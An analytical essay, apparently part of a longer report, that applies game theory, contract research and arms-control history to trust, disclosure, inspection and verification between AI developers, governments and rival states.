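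Starting small can also waste opportunities. Kartal and colleagues ran experiments in which one player chose how much to trust another, who could return the trust or keep the money. In one version, a sender who took no risk received 24. Low trust gave the sender 32 if the receiver returned it and 20 if not, while high trust gave 56 or 0. The researchers compared games with several levels of trust to games with only high trust or none. Across four such comparisons, the gradual option increased the players' combined earnings in only one, where some receivers were computers programmed always to keep the money and trust brought the sender relatively little. In the others, most senders were willing to take the larger risk anyway, so small steps either made no difference to combined earnings or reduced them.

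These results suggest that gradual trust-building is most useful between parties with serious doubts about each other, such as Washington and Beijing. But it takes time, and Kartal and colleagues note that it generally fails when the number of rounds is fixed, because the future is worth less after every round, which gives the sender less reason to raise the stakes. A race with an approaching finish has the same problem. Small tests also can't match the temptation of a decisive lead. Years of honest incident reports are good evidence that a developer will report the next incident, but little evidence of what a government would do with an overwhelming military advantage. Patell and Guest therefore also look for ways to make exploiting the advantage difficult or impossible, so that rivals would not have to rely on signals alone.

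### False alarms

So far, we have assumed that a party that complies never looks as if it cheated. In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter dropped that assumption in a model of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others sell. When the price drops, a firm may have cheated or customers may have bought less. The firms have to respond with a temporary price war even if they all suspect that nobody cheated, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

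The length of the punishment matters a great deal. In the first example, with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, permanent cooperation under perfect monitoring is worth 40 points more today than permanent cheating. If inspectors catch every violation but also raise a false alarm in one honest round out of ten, and the first alarm ends cooperation forever, that advantage falls to about 14. If the parties instead stop cooperating for two rounds and then start again, the advantage is about 34, and the threat still deters cheating. A one-round punishment would be too weak to do so.

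Psychologists have found a similar problem with tit for tat, the strategy of copying a partner's last move. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar report that accidental errors reduced people's cooperation with a partner who followed tit for tat strictly, and they recommend generosity. A generous partner sometimes lets an apparent offence pass, but can't do so every time, or cheating would become worthwhile again.

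People in a simulated AI race also react to their rival's last move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff but increased the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of ending it.

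In the main analysis of 338 people, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. If governments behave the same way, one misread action could start a run of unsafe choices on both sides. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made players who had been competing safely less likely to take risks, but the effect was barely significant in one analysis and not in another. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed. They had expected players to behave more safely when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference.

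Whether a false alarm does lasting damage may depend on who knows about it. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, two parties take turns moving first, and a friendly move sometimes looks hostile. If both can see how each move was read, trustworthy parties eventually recognise each other and settle into peace. If only the observer knows, a party that meets hostility can't tell whether its partner is hostile or is reacting to a misreading of that party's last move. The two can then become trapped in permanent conflict, and this remains a real possibility even when misreadings are very rare. The model assumes that the parties care only about the current round, so it probably overstates the danger for governments that plan ahead. Still, it gives a state that thinks it has caught a rival cheating a good reason to tell the rival what it saw. Intelligence agencies will often object, and the rival may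 suspect that the accusation is invented.

### Trust as checking less

Checking takes money and staff, and trust lets a party check less often. *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, a 2025 paper, defines trust as this reduction in monitoring. In its simulations, the habit of checking trusted partners less did most to promote cooperation when the temptation to cheat was large, and it also helped when accidental errors were moderately common. The definition covers only behaviour, so an official who stops checking a developer because her budget has run out would count as trusting it, whatever she believes about it.

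*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI developers and their users. Developers choose whether to make safe products, which cost more, or unsafe ones, which may bring a penalty from regulators. Users can always adopt the product, never adopt it, or check it and respond to what they find. One kind of user checks every round until the developer has behaved well three times in a row, then only a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, this user averages 4.75 checks instead of ten. Over time, users copy the strategies that earn other users the most, and developers copy successful developers.

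The researchers find three main long-run outcomes:

- Developers make unsafe products and users refuse them. This can last if unsafe products do users more harm than good.
- Developers make unsafe products and users adopt them widely. This can last if the products are still useful on balance and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Developers make safe products and users adopt them widely. This is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

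Trusting users don't change this list, but they affect which outcome a population reaches. In one set of simulations, the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety. Developers still moved to safe products when checks were very cheap, because users who found an unsafe product stopped adopting. When checks cost more, the population went through a repeating cycle in which users checked less to save money, developers took advantage, and users became vigilant again. When checks were more expensive still, most users adopted without checking at first, then gave up on the products altogether after developers exploited them.

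The middle case is the most troubling, because the developers' good behaviour led users to stop the checks that had sustained it. Even when checking takes little effort, vigilance alone doesn't give a stable result, since a user surrounded by safe products always saves a little effort by no longer checking. Unlike these users, a real government can impose the penalty itself, and it deals with a handful of developers rather than a large population. Bashir and colleagues also treat all developers as alike and leave out the possibility that some incidents stay hidden.

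A government could still use the rule of checking less after a good record, but how far it can safely cut back depends on how long it expects the relationship to last. If it catches violations only when it checks, then checking a quarter of the time means q = 0.25 in the first example, and cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 0.8. Two parties with a secure future and a discount factor of 0.95 meet that requirement. If the relationship had a 30% chance of ending each year, the government would have to keep checking a little more than half the time, however good the record.

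## What a written agreement adds

The developers in the repeated game don't need a contract because both know exactly what counts as a broken promise, and either can respond by refusing to cooperate again. Real promises are vaguer, so a written agreement can define what breaks them and how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. It can also grant inspection rights, set penalties, bind the parties' successors, and let outsiders see when someone has broken a promise.

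### What works without a court

When a company breaks a contract with its own government, either side can usually go to court, but no court has comparable power over states. The political scientist Charles Lipson concluded in *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991; reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg, *International Law and International Relations*, 2006) that states have to enforce their treaties themselves, whatever the text says about binding obligations. Some uses of a written agreement depend less on outside enforcement than others.

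A definition of a violation is useful even without a court. The negotiators of the Washington Naval Treaty in the early 1920s did not define "naval base" or "fortification", so the parties could argue about whether Japan was breaking its promise not to fortify its Pacific islands. The limits on ships were much clearer, but *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) points out that several countries still built ships that were too large. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about.

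Inspection rights are also useful without a court to enforce them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a challenge inspection of another at as little as 12 hours' notice, and the inspected member may not refuse (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Without the treaty, a government could turn foreign inspectors away as a matter of sovereignty, but a member that does so violates the treaty and gives the others reason to suspect that it is hiding something. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme despite the treaty until defectors exposed it. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, calls the lack of information about performance a major barrier to cooperation in general.

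Penalties are the part of an agreement most weakened by the lack of a court. Under GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country could veto a ruling against it, and members used sanctions only once. Under WTO rules, retaliation goes ahead unless every member votes to reject the ruling. The injured country still has to retaliate itself, but the other members have agreed in advance that it may. If the agreement also limits the retaliation, a dispute is less likely to lead to a long series of reprisals.

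A later leader can break a signed agreement. Saddam Hussein declared Iraq's 1975 border agreement with Iran null and void, although its text called the frontiers permanent. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after a change of president, though that deal had never been submitted to the Senate as a treaty. A formal commitment can still make reversal slower and more public. If Congress gave the US testing centre a permanent legal basis, for example, a new president could neglect it but would need Congress to pass another law to abolish it. This would partly answer developers' doubts about who will hold their secrets in two years.

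Lipson thinks states sign treaties mainly to put their reputations at stake. Breaking a public promise by senior officials is embarrassing and makes other governments warier of the state's next promise. This deters a state only if others would notice the breach, reject the excuse and later have something the state wants. Nineteenth-century governments that had defaulted on their debts, for instance, tended to settle with their old creditors when they wanted new loans.

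However, Lipson expects reputation to matter least in a war or an economic crisis, when immediate gains and losses outweigh the later benefits of a good reputation. This is a serious problem for AI agreements meant for emergencies, and one more reason not to rely on promises to grant access once a crisis has started.

### Why governments often choose something less formal

States already struggle to make their promises credible, so the legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that they so often leave monitoring and dispute resolution out of their agreements, or choose non-binding texts. Lipson argues that states do this because informality has advantages of its own.

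Informal deals are quicker to reach than treaties. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years to complete. The SALT II treaty on nuclear arms took seven, and the US Senate never ratified it. Governments can also keep an informal deal quiet. The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis through an exchange of letters and secret oral promises, including one about American missiles in Turkey that Washington did not want to be seen trading away. Informal deals are also easier to change. The oil exporters' group OPEC sets its production quotas informally because market conditions shift too quickly for treaties, even though the quotas are central to its members' economies.

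Secrecy can also cause confusion. During the early Cold War, Western European governments agreed to help restrict exports to the Soviet bloc, but asked Washington to keep their cooperation secret because the embargo was unpopular at home. The US Congress, unaware of this cooperation, passed a law to cut off aid to allies that didn't cooperate.

An unspoken agreement is less reliable still, because there may be no agreement at all. One side may think both are holding back in exchange for the other's restraint, while the other is only doing what suits it. Lipson suggests looking at how people react when the pattern breaks, since those who feel betrayed thought they had a bargain and those who are only surprised probably didn't. Two developers that both delay a release might find out, when one of them goes ahead, that they had understood the delays differently.

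### How written and unwritten terms interact

Most working relationships combine written and informal agreements. Economists call the informal part a relational contract. In 1994, George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy showed that a written contract can either support a relational contract or destroy it. In 2003, Jonathan Levin worked out a general limit on what unwritten promises can achieve.

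Suppose a developer and a government have a written testing agreement. They also have some unwritten understandings. The company's engineers mention odd results that nobody asked about, and officials keep what they learn away from the company's competitors. Let S be the combined value of the relationship in each round if both sides keep all these promises, and F the combined value if trust breaks down and they fall back on the written terms alone. With a discount factor of δ, the unwritten promises can last only if the most the parties could gain by breaking them now is no larger than:

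δ(S − F) / (1 − δ)

If δ = 0.8, S = 10 and F = 4, the relationship can withstand a temptation of up to 24. If a new statute compels the company to hand over its models, and this raises F to 8 but leaves S unchanged, the limit falls to 8. Officials then have less reason to protect the company's secrets, because they will get most of what they want even after losing its goodwill. But if the written terms also protect trade secrets, so that engineers talk more freely and S rises to 15, the limit rises to 28. The effect of a written term therefore depends on whether it adds more to S, the value of the relationship while trust lasts, or to F, the value of what remains when trust is gone.

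Evidence from business favours the more optimistic case. Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, used survey data on companies buying information services. Managers who wrote more customised contracts also tended to rely more on trust and shared norms, and the combination went with better performance. Because this was a survey and not an experiment, part of the pattern may come from managers putting more effort into the deals they care about. Poppo and Zenger's explanation is still plausible. A contract makes expectations clear but can't cover everything, so the parties need goodwill for the rest.

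### Taking away a contract, and threatening a fine

A contract may also stop people from learning about each other. If a company keeps a promise that a court would have enforced anyway, its partner can't tell whether the company is trustworthy.

Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan tested this idea in 2002 with a four-round game, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers*. In each round, the first player could keep $8 or pass it on, which tripled it to $24. The second player could then split the money equally or keep $20 and return $4. Some first players were told that their partner had accepted a binding contract for the first two rounds but rejected it for the last two. All of these players passed the money on while the contract applied, but only about 40% did after it ended. Among first players who never had a contract, about 86% passed the money on at the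 start, and that share did not fall in the same way in the third round.

The researchers think that people with contracts credited the contract for their partner's good behaviour. That is probably part of the explanation, but the partner had also just refused to be bound again, which would make most people suspicious even if they had learned something from the earlier rounds. The experiment is therefore better evidence about one side withdrawing from an agreement than about an agreement that expires as planned.

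Malhotra and Murnighan recommend non-binding contracts, which set out what each side expects but leave room to show good faith. *Are non-binding contracts really not worth the paper?* (2006) gives this some support, reporting more trade under non-binding contracts than when contracts bound some of the players. Wording may also matter. In *The cognitive and behavioral impact of promotion and prevention contracts on trust*, people saw their partners as more benevolent when contracts were framed around goals to reach rather than failures to avoid.

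Public records may be a better kind of enforcement in this respect. Kuwabara simulated an online market and found that reputation systems, unlike contracts, reinforced people's general willingness to trust others and to be trustworthy. A buyer who sees a seller's record learns how that seller behaved when cheating was possible. Robbins (2016) qualifies all this work, arguing that constraints do raise trust when people attribute good conduct to the constraint. That trust is adequate as long as the constraint stays in place.

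Threatened penalties can do damage too. In *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (Fehr and Rockenbach, 2003), an investor and a trustee each received ten units of money. The investor could send any amount to the trustee, the researchers tripled it, and the trustee decided how much to return. The investor also named the amount he wanted back, and in one version he could threaten the trustee with a fine of four units for returning less. Each pair played once, anonymously.

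| | Pairs | Share of the tripled money returned | Investor's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine available | 24 | 41% | 11.3 |
| Investor threatened the fine | 30 | 30% | 9.2 |
| Investor could have threatened it but didn't | 15 | 48% | 13.8 |

The threat of a fine reduced what trustees returned mainly when investors made greedy demands. When investors asked for a share that would leave them richer than the trustee, trustees returned 60% without the threat and 22% with it. When investors asked for less, the figures were 43% and 35%, a difference that could easily be chance. Fehr and Rockenbach then showed these results to 50 new investors, and 34 still chose the fine, apparently because they wanted to punish cheats even at a cost to themselves.

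The fine was small compared with the sums at stake, so a selfish trustee had little reason to return much. A heavy penalty might have made trustees return more despite the resentment it caused. The result therefore doesn't show that sanctions generally backfire, but it gives regulators good reason to attach them to duties that developers already regard as fair. Officials would probably lose less goodwill by penalizing a developer for hiding a dangerous flaw than for failing to meet a standard that nobody had agreed on.

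### Do treaties change what states do?

States generally comply with their treaties, often without any serious threat of punishment. Abram and Antonia Chayes and other scholars of what critics call the managerial school conclude that punishment is mostly irrelevant to compliance. They argue that states usually fail to comply because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity, or circumstances have changed, so the best remedies are consultation, technical help and more openness.

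Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply with treaties but reject the conclusion drawn from it. They imagine a school-board member who finds that orchestras that have cut rehearsals play no more wrong notes than the others, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She hasn't noticed that those orchestras now play easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, so a high rate of compliance may only show that they promised what they would have done anyway.

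Deeper cooperation takes states further from what they would otherwise do, which makes cheating more tempting. In the paper's model, two countries begin with tariffs of 100%, and the discount factor is 0.95. The threat of a two-period trade war is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of a permanent one can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The history of trade is consistent with this, since the WTO brought both lower barriers and stronger enforcement. The nuclear and conventional arms treaties at the end of the Cold War fit less well, because they required deep cuts without providing for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they looked. That is reasonable, but it also explains away some of the best evidence against their argument.

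Beth Simmons and Jana von Stein debated the same problem using data on one treaty obligation. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports. Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted this duty were less likely to impose restrictions, which suggested that legal commitment changed their behaviour. Von Stein replied in 2005 that the governments that accepted it were already different from the others, partly in ways researchers can't observe, such as their determination to reform. She used a statistical model that allowed for these hidden differences and found that the commitment itself had little effect.

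Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year, arguing that a treaty can both attract willing states and constrain them afterwards. They objected to the strong assumptions in von Stein's model, compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found that signing had a substantial effect. Neither side settled the matter, because comparing similar countries accounts only for measured differences, and von Stein's method depends on assumptions about unmeasured ones.

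Which of them is right may not matter much to a government deciding whether to rely on a rival. If a treaty attracts only states that intend to comply, signing it is still evidence of that intent. But if the promise is easy to make, states that don't intend to comply will sign too. A developer's good record on pledges it wrote for itself calls for the same caution, because the developer may have made them easy to keep.

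### Planning for change

A demanding promise is also more likely to become intolerable when circumstances change. Lipson notes that arms control treaties could run for several years because weapons took a long time to build and rivals could watch them being built. Negotiators could therefore roughly predict what each side would gain or lose over the treaty's term. Nobody can forecast AI that well, and a better training method could quickly make a balanced deal lopsided.

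A fixed term limits the damage a bad agreement can do. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has modelled short agreements as a way of learning, in which states try out a deal, see who benefits, and then renegotiate. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did something similar over a longer period, agreeing to an initial term of 25 years and extending the treaty indefinitely in 1995. A review date set in advance also gives an unhappy party a reason to stay until then. But parties may save their concessions for the review, or behave well only until it is over.

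Escape clauses allow a party to suspend one duty without leaving the agreement. GATT members, for example, could temporarily protect an industry that a surge of imports was harming. Using the clause should carry a penalty. Suppose a developer has promised to wait for outside testers before each release. Skipping the wait might be worth 2 to the developer in a normal month and 10 in an emergency, such as when customers urgently need a model that can repair a flaw attackers are exploiting. If the penalty is 5, perhaps in the form of a public explanation and a thorough audit afterwards, the developer will use the clause only in the emergency. If the penalty is 1, the developer will use the clause in normal months too, so the promise means very little. If the penalty is 15, a developer that thinks it can get away with breaking the promise in an emergency would do better to break it than to use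 the clause.

Timing matters within the agreement too. Lipson emphasises that each side needs a reason to comply at every point, and he cites Raymond Vernon's work on foreign investment as a warning about deals that benefit one party early and the other late. A developer would face this problem if it handed over an unreleased model today in return for quicker approvals next year. Smaller exchanges at each stage would give both sides less to gain by stopping halfway.

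Another approach is to keep the basic duties fixed and revise the details more often. NATO members have a short treaty and add to it through a series of informal summit declarations. An AI agreement could similarly fix the duties to report incidents and admit inspectors, and let a technical body revise the thresholds. Who controls the revisions then becomes important. States in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate their export controls on arms and technology, and they update the control lists by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has used the consensus rule to block updates.

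Negotiators who use AI to draft such agreements should check for missing clauses. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) found that language models negotiating supply contracts left out provisions for unexpected events unless told to include them. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides.

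### Does experience or formal commitment build trust?

The most direct evidence comes from *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2024), which put 629 people into 37 experimental markets, most lasting 15 rounds. Employers offered wages, and workers chose how hard to work on a scale from 1 to 9. Beforehand, some employers saw results from an earlier session in which workers had repaid high wages with high effort, while others saw results from a session in which workers had given little effort in return.

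When wage promises weren't binding and nobody could recognise a past partner, employers paid what they had promised in only about one deal in eight. Effort averaged about 2.5, regardless of employers' initial trust. Binding wages raised effort to 3.7 when employers began with high trust, compared with 2.3 when they didn't, but the gap shrank over time. When employers could also recognise workers and take their past results into account, effort averaged about 5.5 with high initial trust and 3.3 with low. That gap lasted until shortly before the end, when people had few future deals left to protect.

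If trust means a belief about what the other side prefers, experience builds it more than formal commitment does. But people often need some formal commitment before they can get useful experience. In Bartling and colleagues' markets, workers had little reason to show good faith until employers' promises were binding, and employers could not learn much from what they saw until they could tell the workers apart. A government could likewise bind itself to protect test results and to show its evidence before recalling a model. If a developer then reported problems it had no written duty to report, officials would learn something about its intentions.

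When a formal commitment leaves a party no chance to behave badly, that party's good behaviour reveals very little about whether it can be trusted. This does no harm while the constraint lasts, and where a single betrayal would be catastrophic, a tight constraint is better than a chance to learn whether the other party is trustworthy. It becomes a problem if the constraint ends and the parties act as though they had learned to trust each other. Threats attached to unfair demands also reduce the goodwill that the parties need for everything the agreement doesn't cover.

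Between rival states, a formal agreement depends much more on their past experience with each other, because no court can enforce it and it holds only as far as they want to deal with each other again. If one state expects a decisive lead to remove its need for future dealings, a signature will not restrain it any more than a good record would.

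## What changes when interests partly diverge

Most relationships in AI are less extreme than a race that one state expects to win outright, because the parties want some of the same things and disagree about others.

Developers want revenue, secrecy for their methods and freedom to release models when they choose. Their home governments want security, military use of the best models and an advantage over other countries. Both want to prevent the theft of model weights, and both would suffer if a released model helped someone attack a power grid. Their interests diverge when a release would be profitable but risky, or when officials want a use that the company refuses, as in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Rival states also want safety, but not if it means falling behind. Sometimes one state's precautions protect the other as well. In the early 1960s, for example, the United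 States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

The parties don't need the same reasons for signing an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful limits on weapons have served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once, and that supporters of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty pursued all three. But partners with different reasons may want to stop cooperating at different points, so it helps to know what they disagree about.

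### Different goals or different forecasts

Suppose a developer wants to release a model and an official wants to delay it. They may disagree about how dangerous the model is, or they may agree on the danger but disagree about how much of it is worth accepting. Better evidence can settle only the first kind of disagreement.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when two people start with different estimates, each expects a more informative test to move the other's estimate, on average, towards their own. Suppose the official thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is dangerous, and the developer thinks 20%. A test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The developer expects the test to lower the official's estimate to about 35% on average, and the official expects it to raise the developer's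 to about 41%, so both have a reason to want the test.

If a developer and a government already agree on the danger and differ only over goals, the developer has no reason to expect a neutral test to help its case, and may oppose it. Supporting such a test is therefore some evidence that a developer believes its own forecast. Refusing one is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a confident developer may still refuse a test that would expose its trade secrets.

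### Why an interested party can only be vague

Officials often have to decide before any neutral test is available, so they rely on what the developer tells them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed party that reports to a decision maker who cannot check the report. Economists call this cheap talk, because lying carries no direct penalty.

Suppose a model's true risk is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the number and the government doesn't. The government wants its response to match the risk, and its loss grows with the square of the error. The developer wants the response to be 0.1 below the true risk.

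Suppose a developer wants the government to respond as if the risk were 0.1 lower than it is. If the government believed exact figures, a developer with a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4. Once the government learned to add 0.1, the developer would report 0.3, and soon the government could learn nothing from the figures. A vaguer statement can still be informative. If the developer says only whether the risk is below or above 0.7, the government responds with the average for that range, which is 0.35 or 0.85. A developer whose risk is exactly 0.7 wants a response of 0.6, halfway between the two, so it doesn't mind which statement it makes. A developer with a lower risk prefers 0.35 and one with a higher risk prefers 0.85, so neither has a reason to lie.

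The same reasoning gives the dividing line for any gap between the two sides. Call the line x and the gap b. The government's two responses are x/2 and (1 + x)/2, and a developer at the line must want a response midway between them:

x − b = (2x + 1)/4, so x = 1/2 + 2b

With a gap of 0.1, the line falls at 0.7. With a gap of 0.25, it reaches 1, so the "above" range is empty and talk carries no information. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture notes, derives the general case, in which a third range is possible only if the gap is below 1/12. The last column below compares the government's average squared error with what it would be if the developer said nothing.

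| Gap between preferred responses | What the developer can credibly say | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Below 0.53, between 0.53 and 0.87, or above 0.87 | 81% |
| 0.10 | Below or above 0.70 | 63% |
| 0.20 | Below or above 0.90 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing | 0% |

In every row with some communication, reassurances are vaguer than warnings. "Below 0.7" covers everything from a nearly harmless model to a rather dangerous one, while "above 0.7" covers a much narrower range. So when a company wants to release its model, an official should learn more from its warnings than from its reassurances.

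This also hurts the developer, because a model with a risk of only 0.05 still gets the response meant for 0.35. Crawford and Sobel find that, under some further assumptions, both sides would prefer the most detailed communication possible if they had to choose before the developer learned the risk. But Dean points out that a small gap between their interests doesn't guarantee useful communication. If officials ignore every report, the developer has no reason to make its reports informative, and officials then have no reason to start listening.

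The model describes a single exchange in which lies go unpunished. A developer that must report again next year, or that faces a fine for false statements, can credibly say more. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and evidence that nobody can fake at the other.

### When silence is informative

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied evidence that its holder can withhold but can't falsify. Suppose developers' risk levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each developer has a certified test result and always wants the mildest possible response. If officials treated silence as a sign of average risk, 0.5, every developer with a lower risk would publish. Only those above 0.5 would stay silent, so officials would raise their estimate for silence to 0.75, and developers between 0.5 and 0.75 would publish too.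 This would continue until only a developer with the riskiest possible model had no reason to publish. Officials can therefore learn every result without compelling anyone to disclose it, as long as they assume the worst about silence.

The argument requires officials to know that a result exists. If there is a 50% chance that the developer never ran the test, a developer with a risk above about 0.59 does better by staying silent, because officials can't distinguish it from one with nothing to report. A developer may also avoid running a test that it expects to fail. Officials would therefore benefit from a reliable record of which tests a company has run, even if the record left out the results.

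Disclosure can also harm the developer, for example by revealing how it trained the model. If publishing harms the developer as much as a 0.1 increase in the government's response would, developers with risks above 0.8 stay silent. If it harms them as much as a 0.5 increase would, no developer publishes. A developer may also stay silent because it expects the other side to use the result to demand better terms.

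Governments can look for evidence elsewhere, but this may change what developers tell them. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) finds that a decision maker's own information can make an expert's reports less informative. Kartik and colleagues find that when disclosure is costly, better outside information can even leave the decision maker worse off, because it can discourage others from disclosing what they know. A government that builds its own testing body should therefore not assume that developers will keep volunteering as much information, and it may need to require some reports.

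### What an inspection gives away

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, and before the 2003 invasion senior American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding such weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors because he feared for his survival. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled Saddam's personal security, so inspectors who examined it would also have learned how to reach him.

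Coe and Vaynman build a general theory from this problem. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit what it learns. Suppose deterrence requires a 60% chance of detecting cheating, but any inspection with more than a 50% chance reveals enough to make an attack worthwhile. Then no level of monitoring would satisfy both sides.

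In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether the parties were complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the parties could make inspections as thorough as they needed. The prospects for agreement are worse in Gan's model of an AI pause, where the resources used for monitoring can outweigh the gains from cooperation. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring usually costs a negligible amount compared with an arms race.

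Arms control between the world wars gives the theory some support. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could watch being built, but not armies or aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted these partly because they would reveal what its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard." If France saw how weak Britain was, it might stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it. Spying on shipyards was less reliable than this account suggests, since the United States missed most of Japan's violations, but governments trusted it enough to sign.

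Coe and Vaynman call arms control exceedingly rare, though they don't count agreements. The three arms races they study, including the Cold War, account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but fear of inspection did not necessarily cause 40% of all arming. States may also have refused limits because they wanted superiority. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through an agreement. But its rival would have to accept inferiority in writing, which many governments would find hard.

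An offer to open one's facilities to inspection is good evidence of intent only if the other side might accept. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

### Weights, methods and locations

Some facts about AI are much safer to reveal than others. A developer can't safely hand a model's weights to a rival's inspectors. If the inspectors test the model on the developer's computers instead, they can't be sure it's the one in use.

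Training methods are harder to protect during an inspection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to check a developer, including staff interviews, audits of documents and training records, and code reviews. These could show whether a company had used a forbidden algorithm, but they could also teach a rival how to train better models, and that disclosure can't be undone. A home government is usually a safer inspector than a foreign one, although a company may still worry that officials will leak its methods to competitors.

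The location of a commercial data centre is often the least sensitive of the three. Satellites can already detect the heat and cooling equipment of large sites, so confirming an address gives away little. The address of a hidden or military site is much more useful to an attacker, and owners can make such sites harder to find by building underground or releasing the heat into a large body of water.

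Inspectors who enter a data centre may learn much more than its location. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same cluster of chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector checking the size of one training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites matter to national security.

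Better monitoring technology may not solve the problem. Daley argues that an AI system able to detect forbidden training could also work out a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records, perhaps years after inspectors collected them. The inspected state would then share less, its rival would be less sure that it was complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspections. This is a prediction about agreements that don't yet exist, but the early steps closely resemble what happened in Iraq.

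### Which safety research rivals could share

Rivals could make monitoring more acceptable by developing the methods together, but joint research also has risks. Bucknall and colleagues considered whether cooperation might advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm. Given these risks, they judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

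Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting weights, mostly record what all sides already know. That leaves little to steal, although governments may try to write standards that favour their own companies. Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train dangerous models, and a partner could tamper with the cluster.

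Evaluations can reveal how to make a model more capable. Measuring the most a model can do requires techniques for drawing out its full ability, which a rival can use to improve its own systems. One early technique was to tell the model to think step by step, which raised performance on many tasks. Joint tests of offensive cyber abilities could also expose national secrets, whereas tests for false or biased content usually would not.

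Verification research mostly doesn't advance AI itself, because it aims to confirm claims rather than improve models. But partners who design a monitoring device for chips may have to reveal how their existing hardware works, and inspectors could learn about a chip's vulnerabilities or a building's security systems. A partner could also hide a "verification backdoor" in the design and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. This should work better for software than for chips, because outsiders can't easily confirm that a factory followed the published design.

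The ranking is based on reasoning about risks, not measurements, and the researchers didn't compare how much good each kind of research would do. Even so, verification seems a sensible place to start, because both sides especially need to trust the result and each is more likely to trust an instrument it helped build.

### Narrower claims

Sometimes the parties can learn what they need from a narrower inspection. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of almost any Soviet missile facility at any time under an agreement on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. It later proposed access to only one production site, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides judged the arrangement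 adequate and safe enough to accept.

Privacy-preserving checks are meant to let a state show, for example, that an AI training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation, without revealing anything else. Daley wants the inspected party to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but calls it conjecture that such protections would hold against a hostile state.

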